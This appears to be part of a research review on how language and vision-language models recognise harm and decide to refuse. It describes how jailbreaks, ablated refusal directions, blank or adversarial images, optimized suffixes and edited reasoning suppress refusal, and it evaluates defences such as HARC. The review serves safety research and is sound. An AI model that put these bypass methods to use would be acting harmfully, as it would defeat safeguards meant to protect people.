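Chua and colleagues ablated the refusal direction to make the model write harmful answers it would not normally write. With persona framing and rewriting, the harm and refusal signals both returned strongly while the model wrote its answer. With code disguise, the harm signal returned only in part. They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it, even when it did not recognize the request as harmful, and that the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer.

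"Recognition" may be too strong a word. The harm direction in the answer contrasts text on dangerous subjects with text on harmless ones, so it would reflect the subject matter even if the model made no judgement about it. The researchers also measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, which makes a strong signal more likely. If a model keeps complying while its refusal signal is high, that signal does not control the answer at that stage.

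### Training harm and refusal to rise together

HARC stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. If recognizing harm always brought refusal with it, an attacker would have to suppress both, so the training tries to link them. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harm direction and the residual stream at the end of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the corresponding cosine for refusal at the end of the template. For each harmful request, the training reduces the penalty

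$$L = \max(0,\;0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\;0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. For a harmless request, the penalty applies to any cosine above zero. The same penalties act on the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch requests whose harm shows up only there. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Because training gradually moves the directions, the researchers recompute them every 200 steps.

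The researchers tested HARC on four attack types: rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code disguise. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. HARC lowered this score from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

The next table separates the parts of the training. Its attack score covers rewriting, persuasion and code disguise. The other columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

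| Training | Llama, attack score | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.091 |
| Refusal examples only | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Also keep harmless answers unchanged | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Also raise both signals in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Also raise both signals in the answer instead | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
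| Also raise both signals in both places | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Most of the protection comes from training on refusals, which doesn't depend on any theory of harm directions, but that training alone makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. The third row is the fairest comparison for the coupling. Compared with it, the full method cuts the attack score by about half on both models and refuses fewer harmless requests, so the two directions give training a useful target.

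This doesn't establish that a broken link between harm and refusal made the original models vulnerable. The penalty adds two independent terms, so a model could satisfy the second by raising its refusal signal on harmful requests, whether or not its harm signal caused the rise. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the training enforces the coupling only indirectly, though the two directions did move closer together in the trained layers. Training that raised only the refusal signal would show how much the harm term contributes, and training with random directions would show whether the choice of direction matters.

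The researchers also left persona framing out of their tests of attack success, although they showed that training moved persona prompts into the harmful region. Persona framing is the clearest case of a model still recognizing harm while its refusal is suppressed, so restoring the link between recognition and refusal should help most there.

Code disguise is a more revealing test, because the theory predicts that coupling should do little against it. If neither signal is present, the training has nothing to amplify. As predicted, HARC lowered the score for this attack only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. This limit is not absolute, however, since the score fell from 0.688 to 0.242 on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

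Chua and colleagues left out optimized suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. But that analysis used a single direction, so neither study measured how a suffix affects each of the two signals.

### Harm and refusal features under failed attacks

Comparing successful and failed attacks can show which signal matters for the outcome. Yeo and colleagues did this using the harm and refusal features from their sparse autoencoders. They started with harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, about 70% of which succeeded on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o then rewrote each request to make the harm explicit again. The researchers kept the pairs in which the model refused the explicit version, and measured how much less active the features were on the disguised version.

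| Disguised request | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | −73% | −49% | −40% | −10% |
| Failed | −18% | −30% | −10% | −5% |

In Gemma, failed attacks lowered the harm features by 30%, more than they lowered the refusal features. The model still refused, so a partial loss of recognition was not enough for a jailbreak. Successful attacks differed from failed ones mainly in how far the refusal features fell. Llama's harm features hardly changed in either case, although the disguise was meant to hide the harm.

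Gemma may also have recognized the harm better than the table suggests. Yeo and colleagues found the large differences mainly at the final chat tokens, where refusal forms. An average over the whole prompt could therefore fall substantially even if the model still represented the harm at the tokens of the request.

A separate test points to the same difference between the models. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones, then applied it to disguised requests that had succeeded. It classified about 97% of them as harmful in Llama and 48% in Gemma. The researchers counted these classifications as errors because they wanted the probe to predict compliance. As a measure of whether the models recognized the harm, the figures are consistent with the feature results, but the probe could also have reacted to the unusual form of the disguised prompts.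 A probe restricted to the refusal features was much better at telling the successful attacks from ordinary harmful requests.

### Attack types compared

The table brings together the evidence on each type of attack. The harm reading is the one before the answer begins.

| Attack type | Refusal signal | Harm reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Suppressed | Intact | HARC, on Llama; less clear on Qwen |
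| Rewriting | Still active | Suppressed | HARC, on Llama; less clear on Qwen |
| Code disguise | Suppressed | Suppressed | HARC, on Llama and Qwen |
| Innocent-looking disguise | Suppressed | Halved in Gemma, nearly intact in Llama | Sparse autoencoders |
| Prefilled agreement | Bypassed | Intact by construction | Order of the tokens |
| Optimized suffix | Suppressed | Probably intact at the request, uncertain after the suffix | Mostly indirect |

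The second and fourth rows conflict, although both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on requests reworded to look harmless. In one, the rewording removed the harm reading but left refusal active, while in the other it weakened refusal and barely affected the harm reading. The attacks came from different sources, which may explain some of the difference. The methods also differ, since one study compares average states at single tokens and the other tracks individual features chosen for their effect on refusal. Until someone applies both methods to the same prompts, how an attack type is classified will depend partly on which method is used.

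Intent-free inputs most likely work as persona framing does, lowering refusal while the model still recognizes the harm. The evidence that they lower refusal is fairly firm for text, because refusal measurements cover thousands of suffixes on several models. The evidence that recognition survives is weaker. A suffix leaves the request in plain words and can't alter the vectors at the request's own tokens, because it comes after them. Latent Guard also performed comparably to Llama Guard in tests that included suffixes. But Chua and colleagues did not test suffixes, Yeo and colleagues could not get optimized ones to work, and the 2024 study that did include suffixes found lower harm readings, though at a token where refusal interferes. The argument from token order also does not cover an image placed before the request.

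Even firm evidence that a complying model still recognizes the harm would not settle whether the adversarial input carries a general harmfulness. Such evidence would rule out the idea that the model mistakes the request for an innocent one. But it would fit both suppressed refusal and a harmful mode, in which the model recognizes the harm and produces it anyway.

A model might also represent the harm at some tokens but not at others. Successful suffixes reduce the request's influence on the template tokens, so those tokens may receive little information about harm even though the request's own tokens still contain it. Researchers could check this by measuring activations along the harmfulness direction at every token from the end of the request, through the suffix, to the start of the answer, using random suffixes of the same length as a control.

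## Whether an image hides the harm or only stops the refusal

An image placed before a request can change how a model represents that request, whereas a suffix cannot change how the model represents the words before it. The image might therefore keep the model from detecting the harm, and vision-language researchers disagree about whether this happens. The perception-failure hypothesis holds that adding an image makes the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The recognize-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis holds that the model still detects the harm and the image only stops it from refusing.

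### The effect of a blank image

Both hypotheses have to explain why a blank image can act as a jailbreak. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) assembled 750 harmful instructions on subjects such as violence, privacy and animal abuse, now known as the HADES dataset. They gave several models each instruction by itself, with a blank image, and with a photograph of the harmful subject. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated harmful.

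| Model | Text only | Blank image | Harmful photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The blank image more than doubled LLaVA's rate, raising it by 28.13 percentage points (Wei and colleagues). The image contained no goal and nothing harmful, so it cannot have worked by conveying harmfulness to the model.

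Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found an even larger effect in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of another set of harmful requests without an image and 56.9% with a blank one. With harmless everyday photographs, the rate was a similar 61.5%. In the 13B version, the photographs had slightly less effect than the blank image. Liu and colleagues propose that the language model learned to refuse while processing text alone, and that any image moves its internal state away from the region where this training works. This explanation doesn't require the image to be harmful, but it leaves open whether the model stops recognizing harm or only stops refusing.

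A blank image does not always help the attacker, either. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding one changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings with open models, making them stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in most models, so input length alone does not explain it.

### The case for perception failure

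Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied requests with harmless wording, in which only the picture revealed the dangerous subject. For comparison, they replaced each picture with the model's own caption of it. They then trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones at the last input token.

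In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time with captions and about 65% with images. A probe trained on the captioned requests classified about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe. When Zou and colleagues asked models directly whether a request was harmful, the models also answered less accurately if the request included an image. This last result is hard to reconcile with the rival hypothesis, because a model that recognizes harm should be able to report it.

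But the models had generated the captions from the pictures, so they could evidently identify much of what the pictures showed. They seem to fail at using that content to judge that the request is harmful.

The measurements may also have mixed up harm and refusal. Zou and colleagues computed a direction from harmful to harmless text requests at the last token, then compared it with the shift that each image caused in the model's state. The cosine between the two was above 0.7 for images that led to harmful answers and below 0.2 for images that did not. They conclude that successful images make requests look safer to the model. However, refusal forms at the last tokens before the answer, so images that only suppressed the refusal could give the same result.

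Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, used a dataset that pairs each safe picture with one harmless and one harmful instruction. In three LLaVA models, the internal states for harmful and harmless instructions formed separate groups when there were no pictures, but mixed together when pictures were added. Wei and colleagues object that the perception-failure hypothesis relies on data where only the picture conveys the harm. That objection doesn't apply well to this experiment, because many of the harmful instructions came with safe pictures.

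A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues averaged the internal vectors over all the tokens, including the image tokens. Suppose an image takes up 500 tokens and each instruction takes up 20. If the image comes first, its vectors are the same for both instructions, so averaging shrinks the difference between the instructions to 20/520, or about 4%, of its original size. The two averages for each image would then be nearly the same even if the model clearly distinguished the instructions at the text tokens.

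### The case for recognition without refusal

Wei and colleagues left the harm in the text and added pictures. Their main evidence is that the harmful requests the models answered form a group separate from both refused and benign requests. They found this group in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B by comparing 7,290 harmful inputs with 3,000 ordinary questions about pictures. In LLaVA's middle and late layers, linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly.

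This evidence is weaker than it looks. The benign and harmful requests came from different datasets, so a probe could have separated them by their typical wording, which probes for harm are known to rely on. The separation between refused and answered requests is also unsurprising, since the last token's state contains information about the words the model is about to write. Even if the states contain information about harm, the model might not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

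Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial share of the harmful answers, including answers to requests where only the picture conveyed the harm. They counted a warning whenever an answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, but some of the phrases are very general, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In the paper's own example of a harmful answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection, though the answer ends with a genuine warning that the activity is illegal. Even a genuine warning may be a habit of style learned in training, or a response to harmful content the model has just written, so it doesn't show that the model recognized the harm before it began to answer.

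The blank-image study provides better evidence. It found that models encoded the request's own tokens the same way with and without the image, but that the image affected the final decision to refuse or answer. In three of the five models examined, the image also changed the refusal signal. This fits the second hypothesis, that the image only stops the refusal, at least for blank images.

### How much depends on what the picture shows

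Wei and colleagues measure an image's contribution by the jailbreak-related shift $s$, which is how far the image moves the model's state along the jailbreak direction $d$ from refused to answered harmful requests. To compare layers fairly, they divide $s$ by the length of the image's whole effect, $\Delta h$:

$$\tilde s = \frac{s}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

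For example, if an image moves the state by (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), then $s$ is 3 and the normalized shift $\tilde s$ is 0.6. In the experiments, $\tilde s$ tended to be above 0.3 when the model answered a harmful request and below 0.1 for benign inputs.

Wei and colleagues then varied how much harmful content a picture showed. They covered illustrations of the harmful subjects with different amounts of noise, up to pure noise. The more of the illustration remained visible, the larger the shift in LLaVA and the more often the model complied. In another test, they used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to rank five illustrations for each request by how well they matched its text. Closer matches produced larger shifts and more compliance, although the requests were the same at every rank.

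A purely intent-free explanation can't account for this, because it implies that the content of the picture makes no difference. The figures from Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it matters. The harmful photographs raised LLaVA's rate by 42 points over text alone. The blank image accounted for two thirds of that increase, but for less than a third of the increase in MiniGPT-4.

A picture that closely matches a harmful request repeats the request's goal and probably also shows more of the harm than a poor match does, so the effect of a close match doesn't show that pictures carry a general harmfulness. Researchers could separate these effects by pairing requests with pictures of an unrelated harm. If general harmfulness were responsible, a picture of violence should help a request about fraud succeed nearly as much as a picture of fraud does.

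In newer models, refusal usually depends more on the text than on the image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models, and five refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests whatever the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, refusals fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half the cases where it switched to complying, it mentioned the image first. The image may have provided a context in which answering seemed appropriate, rather than hiding the harm or adding to it.

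### Removing the shift

The defence that Wei and colleagues built subtracts the shift just before the model writes its first token, but only when the normalized shift is large:

$$\hat h = h - s\,d \qquad \text{if } \tilde s > 0.2$$

In the example above, the image's effect changes from (3, 4) to (0, 4), which removes the part along $d$ and keeps the rest of the information from the picture. The table shows the percentage of HADES requests that succeeded without and with the defence. In the first two columns, each picture combined an illustration with typed keywords.

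| Model | Harm in the text | Harm only in the picture | Pictures with an optimized part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 67.0 → 35.3 | 76.1 → 11.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 66.8 → 9.2 | 58.2 → 2.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 67.7 → 3.6 | 31.4 → 7.6 |

The defence had little effect on ordinary tasks. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two other tests did not change. Across six models, MM-Vet scores fell by at most 1.2 points and scores on a science test by at most 1.5. The newest of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, needed less protection, since only 2.4% of the openly harmful requests succeeded without the defence.

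The direction influences refusal. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left LLaVA's rate almost unchanged, at 84.2%. When Wei and colleagues added a typical jailbreak shift to harmful requests that LLaVA had refused, LLaVA answered 79.9% of them harmfully, compared with 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction.

But this does not settle whether the model recognizes the harm. Because $d$ is the difference between answering and refusing, subtracting it should restore refusal under either hypothesis. The defence that Zou and colleagues proposed provides a more informative comparison because it corrects movement along the direction from harmful to harmless text. In Wei and colleagues' tests with harm in the text, this defence lowered LLaVA's rate only from 84.9% to 72.9%. It should have lowered the rate more if images worked mainly by making requests look harmless.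 However, it lowered ShareGPT4V's rate from 71.7% to 26.5%, and Zou and colleagues report large reductions in their own tests, so this evidence only moderately favours the hypothesis that images stop the refusal without hiding the harm.

The results are hard to interpret for requests whose harm is only in the picture. Without the picture, such a request is vague and harmless, so restoring the text's own position along $d$ may not make the model refuse. The model might instead give a vague answer, which would be scored as a refusal because every answer not judged harmful was.

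The last column is also weaker evidence about adversarial images than it seems, because Li and colleagues combined the optimized part with an illustration and typed keywords. Pictures with only the illustration and keywords succeeded at least as often in all three models, so the measured shift could come entirely from the readable content. Researchers would need to test an optimized image alone to learn whether it works along the same direction.

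### Harm in the text and harm in the picture

Each hypothesis could be right for some inputs. A model can recognize harm stated in the text without using the picture. If only the picture conveys the harm, the model must first connect the picture to the request, which it may fail to do.

Models seem to detect harm more reliably when an image contains harmful text than when it is a harmful photograph. In the study of ten models, refusal rates for harmful photographs with a neutral request ranged from 10 to 93%, depending on the model. When the picture contained harmful text instead, they ranged from 61 to 100%.

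Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, examined cases where an image and a request are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, whether a request about crossing the road is safe can depend on the traffic light in the picture. They made 60 pairs of pictures, with only one such detail differing within each pair, and asked three models whether each picture and request were safe together. They also asked a factual question about the detail, such as whether the light was red.

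In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly judged a dangerous combination to be safe, it answered the factual question correctly, so it had detected the hazard. But it explicitly judged the combination to be safe, so these were not cases where a model recognized the harm and failed to refuse.

The researchers found that when the model missed a hazard, the image tokens still represented it as strongly as in cases the model judged correctly. But at the text tokens after the image, the hazard changed the internal state only 9 to 20% as much as in those correct cases. When the model answered the factual question about the same picture, the figure was 75 to 85%. Strengthening the attention from the text to the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. The study shows how a model can detect a dangerous object and still fail to recognize the danger, although it tested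 yes-or-no judgements rather than requests that a model might refuse.

Universal adversarial images, including those optimized on derogatory sentences, normally accompany a request that states its harm in words. The model therefore probably recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, unless the image disrupts its reading of the text. One could test this by giving a model the same harmful request with and without the image, and in each case asking it separately to answer the request and to judge whether the request is harmful. If the model called the request harmful with the image present but still answered it, the image would have stopped the refusal without hiding the harm.

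## What the refusal decision reads

If a model recognizes that a request is harmful and still complies, its refusal decision doesn't use all the information the model has. An adversarial input would have to change much of the model's understanding of a request to prevent a refusal that depended on all of it. But if refusal depends on one narrow signal, an input with no goal and no harmful content could prevent it by weakening that signal.

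Researchers often describe refusal and understanding as "separate", which can mean three different things:

- **Different directions.** The two correspond to different directions in the residual stream.
- **Different causes.** Some change in the information about a request affects one but not the other.
- **Different circuits.** Different attention heads and layers compute them.

None of these implies the others. For instance, the same heads could write two directions at right angles. There is plenty of evidence for different directions, but the evidence for different causes comes mostly from one model, and there is still little evidence for different circuits.

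### Moral content before and after safety training

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson of Distiller Labs, examines which information about a request affects refusal. Most of the work uses OLMo-3-7B, because its developer, Ai2, also released versions saved during training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a difference of means between moral and neutral texts in each of three datasets. The three resulting directions and all their combinations form what the paper calls the moral subspace.

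This moral content formed early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity with its final form was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end. The refusal direction formed mostly in later training. Contrasting harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model gave a direction whose cosine similarity with the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155. That is about twice what a random direction would plausibly reach (0.070), so pretraining produced a weak precursor.

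The figures 0.999 and 0.155 are not directly comparable, because the first describes stability within pretraining and the second compares the model before and after the later training. Over that later training, the cosine for moral content fell to 0.757, so the contrast with 0.155 is smaller but still large.

Reblitz-Richardson then removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3's weights. Refusals on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to 0%, while accuracy on moral questions stayed about the same (73% and 75%, a difference of one question in 48). The table shows results for three models, in percent, on a different set of harmful requests.

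| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral accuracy before | Moral accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 | 0 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 47.5 | 75 | 60.4 |

Removing the refusal direction from Llama only halved refusals and also damaged its moral judgement. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction. At half strength, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy by 8 points without reducing refusals.

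The result also depends on how researchers remove the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from the output of a single layer in OLMo-3, instead of from the weights, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. The model changed its decision on half of the 100 requests, sometimes from answering to refusing and sometimes from refusing to answering. In GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction removed refusal without making the answers incoherent. The most effective direction that kept them coherent reversed only 4% of refusals.

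### Why a low cosine shows little

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement, which separates approving from disapproving verdicts. At the token just before the answer, their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. These values establish neither near-independence nor a slight connection. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012, but that baseline doesn't apply here because a model's internal states at this token vary in far fewer dimensions.

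The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction of variation, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 15 when the variance is split equally among fifteen directions, and close to 1 when one direction has almost all of it. At the token before the answer, the ratio was between about 8 and 15 in all four models. At tokens within the text, it was roughly 3 to 9 times higher in the three models for which the paper reports both positions.

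In a space with 15 equally used dimensions, the typical cosine between random directions is about $1/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.26, and nearly three in ten random pairs have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10. Chance could therefore easily produce the low cosines in OLMo-3 (0.10) and Llama, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. The comparison could also miss a real overlap, since random directions with OLMo-3's own pattern of variation can have cosines of up to about 0.41.

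*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a related failure in a test of how much of a direction lies within the moral subspace. At the same token in OLMo-3, known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. If the test cannot detect known moral directions, a low score for refusal is no evidence that refusal lacks moral content.

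Cosines also depend on where researchers measure the directions. In GPT-OSS, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions is only 0.16 when the refusal direction comes from a later point than the harm direction. It is 0.98 when both come from the end of the instruction, partly because the same kinds of examples define both, and 0.49 during the model's written reasoning.

Two directions can be at exact right angles and still not be independent. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a second direction that controls refusal and is at right angles to the usual one. Ablating either direction cannot directly change the other at the same point in the model, but it weakened the other in later layers because the layers in between had mixed their effects.

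### The interchange rank sweep

An interchange test provides causal evidence by copying information from one run of a model into another. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similarly worded requests that differ morally, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. The test on OLMo-3 had four steps:

1. Copy internal values from the run on one request into the run on the other, and measure how far the refusal signal moves just before the answer. This is the full effect.
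2. Repeat the copy, but change only the part that lies along the most prominent direction of moral content.
3. Divide the resulting effect by the full effect.
4. Widen the copied part to 3, 8 and then 16 moral directions.

The same procedure gives a figure for the model's moral-judgement signal. If $k$ is the number of moral directions copied, the response of either signal is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

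A response of 1 would mean that the $k$ directions account for the whole effect.

| Moral directions copied | Response of moral judgement | Response of refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Copying more moral directions continued to affect judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying only one harm direction gave a refusal response of 0.33, close to that plateau, and copying random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm and uses little of the other moral content that judgement uses.

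The results fit this conclusion but leave much of refusal unexplained. About 76% of the full effect came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction alone accounted for only a third. Most of what moves the refusal signal is therefore neither the measured moral content nor this one harm direction. It could be a richer representation of harm, or differences in wording between the paired requests. The test shows that refusal uses little of the moral content, but not that it uses only one thin signal.

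The sample was also small. The refusal figures combine 23 pairs from the original run with 19 from a replication, and the 19 new pairs alone gave an inconclusive result. The judgement figures come from pairs that both runs shared, so the replication did not retest them. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two responses directly, using the original moral subspace, and found a difference of 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39). A reliable answer would take about 140 pairs.

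The test measured the model's internal signals, not whether it refused. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of requests even at the highest level of harmful intent, so there were few refusals to measure.

#### Results in other models

Llama used moral content more broadly. At layer 12, before its decision appeared to be settled, copying moral content produced a response of 0.85 in refusal and 0.79 in judgement, while the harm direction alone gave 0.59. These results agree with the removal experiment, in which Llama's moral accuracy fell along with its refusals. If refusal in Llama uses much of the same content as judgement, an input may have to disturb more of the model to prevent refusal. But OLMo-3's responses at layer 12 were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than in the main test, so the contrast between the two models depends partly on the layer.

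Qwen's refusal response reached 0.54, above the 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether its refusals depended less on moral content than its judgements did.

There was no interchange test for GPT-OSS, but its refusals could change when Reblitz-Richardson wrote part of its reasoning. Inserting an argument that a harmful request was legitimate made the model answer 6 of 10 requests it had refused, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. Inserting an argument that a harmless request was dangerous made it refuse all 7 requests tested. The model's first reading of a request therefore does not settle whether it refuses, and an input could in principle change the reasoning without hiding the harm or directly suppressing refusal.

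Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply-inversion test on Llama-3.1-8B with random directions of equal strength as a control. The harm direction reversed none of the model's answers, while some random directions reversed more than half. This result weakens reply inversion as causal evidence that a direction represents harm, though it covers only one model and one way of steering.

### More than one refusal direction

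The idea of a single thin signal also conflicts with evidence that several directions control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions with gradients instead of subtracting averages. The search favored directions that made the model refuse harmless requests when added, and that stopped it from refusing harmful requests when ablated, with little change to its answers to harmless ones.

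They then extended the search to a cone, which contains every combination of several basic directions with no negative amounts:

$$C = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i b_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0\right\}, \quad \text{excluding the zero vector}$$

The basic directions $b_i$ are at right angles. Two of them form a cone that covers a quarter of a plane, and every direction within it should control refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked 256 directions sampled from each cone. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, but larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

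The directions in a cone could still all act on one mechanism. To look for distinct mechanisms, the researchers searched for directions whose presence in the model does not change in any layer when another direction is ablated, a property they call representational independence. They found several, and ablating any one of them stopped more refusals than ablating random directions did. Ablating them together worked better than ablating one, and in Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual refusal direction.

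The researchers also optimized GCG suffixes to weaken one of these directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore influence refusal by means other than the usual direction, and researchers who measured only that direction could mistake the effect for a harmful mode.

However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all the directions on the same target answers, which they had produced using the usual refusal direction. Optimization might also find directions that can stop refusal but that the model doesn't normally use. The suffix experiment does not rule this out, because the researchers optimized the suffixes to affect the direction. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) used a faster method and found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and in the reasoning model Qwen 3. Researchers don't yet know how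 the subspaces from different methods relate to one another.

#### A common core with different forms

Different reasons for refusing also produce different directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals for safety in six models, and found that the two kinds were less alike than their matched controls at every layer. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that a single direction captured Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests well, while its mistaken refusals of harmless requests varied with the task. The cosine similarity between these two kinds of refusal was 0.41 at layer 17.

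Despite these differences, the kinds of refusal share a substantial common component alongside their specific ones, so an attacker doesn't necessarily have to defeat each kind separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and tested whether ablating each one stopped refusals across all of them. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the direction for a single kind stopped between 0 and 14% of refusals, while ablating a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 81%. Ablating the combined direction stopped 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama 3.

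A direction can also change the wording of a refusal without changing whether the model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) added Gemma-2-9B's direction for harmful requests while the model was refusing to reveal its own instructions. The model still refused, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions produced at most 2.16.

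Some directions associated with refusal may not track danger. A direction computed by contrasting stock phrases of refusal with phrases of agreement can respond more to whether a sentence is a command or a statement than to whether its subject is dangerous. This concern applies less directly to the usual refusal direction, which is computed from harmful and harmless requests. Both sets are mostly instructions, though they can still differ in wording and subject.

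### Whether detection and refusal use different circuits

Differences between models suggest that detecting a subject does not determine how a model responds to it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) argues that detection and behaviour are separate systems joined by a learned connection, which varies between models. Its evidence comes from political censorship in Chinese models, where probes detect sensitive subjects equally well in models that answer very differently.

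Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for that connection in both political censorship and refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for a sensitive subject forms at layers 15 and 16. One attention head at layer 17 then acts as a gate, and later heads strengthen the signal toward refusal. Frank identified the gate by swapping each candidate head's output between sensitive and ordinary prompts. Removing the gate weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. Frank found the same order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, with the gate at layer 13 in both.

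This is the most direct evidence that refusal has components beyond those that detect content, but the gates do not control refusal by themselves. Replacing the gate's output in Qwen with its output for an ordinary prompt closed only 1.1% of the measured gap between sensitive and ordinary prompts. Phi refused all 30 test prompts after Frank disabled its gate, and still refused 18 when Frank intervened on 26 heads across several layers. The components that detect content and those that produce refusal may also overlap, since the experiments did not test whether the detection layers help produce refusal in other ways.

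Khindkar and Povarova also argue for different circuits, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing questions about the model itself. Ablating the features for one kind of refusal at layer 20 mostly affected that kind, and the two effects appeared at different depths. But two detectors at different depths that feed one shared refusal mechanism could produce the same pattern. At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests affected both kinds of refusal, which fits a shared mechanism at least as well as separate circuits do. Each comparison used only 10 to 20 prompts.

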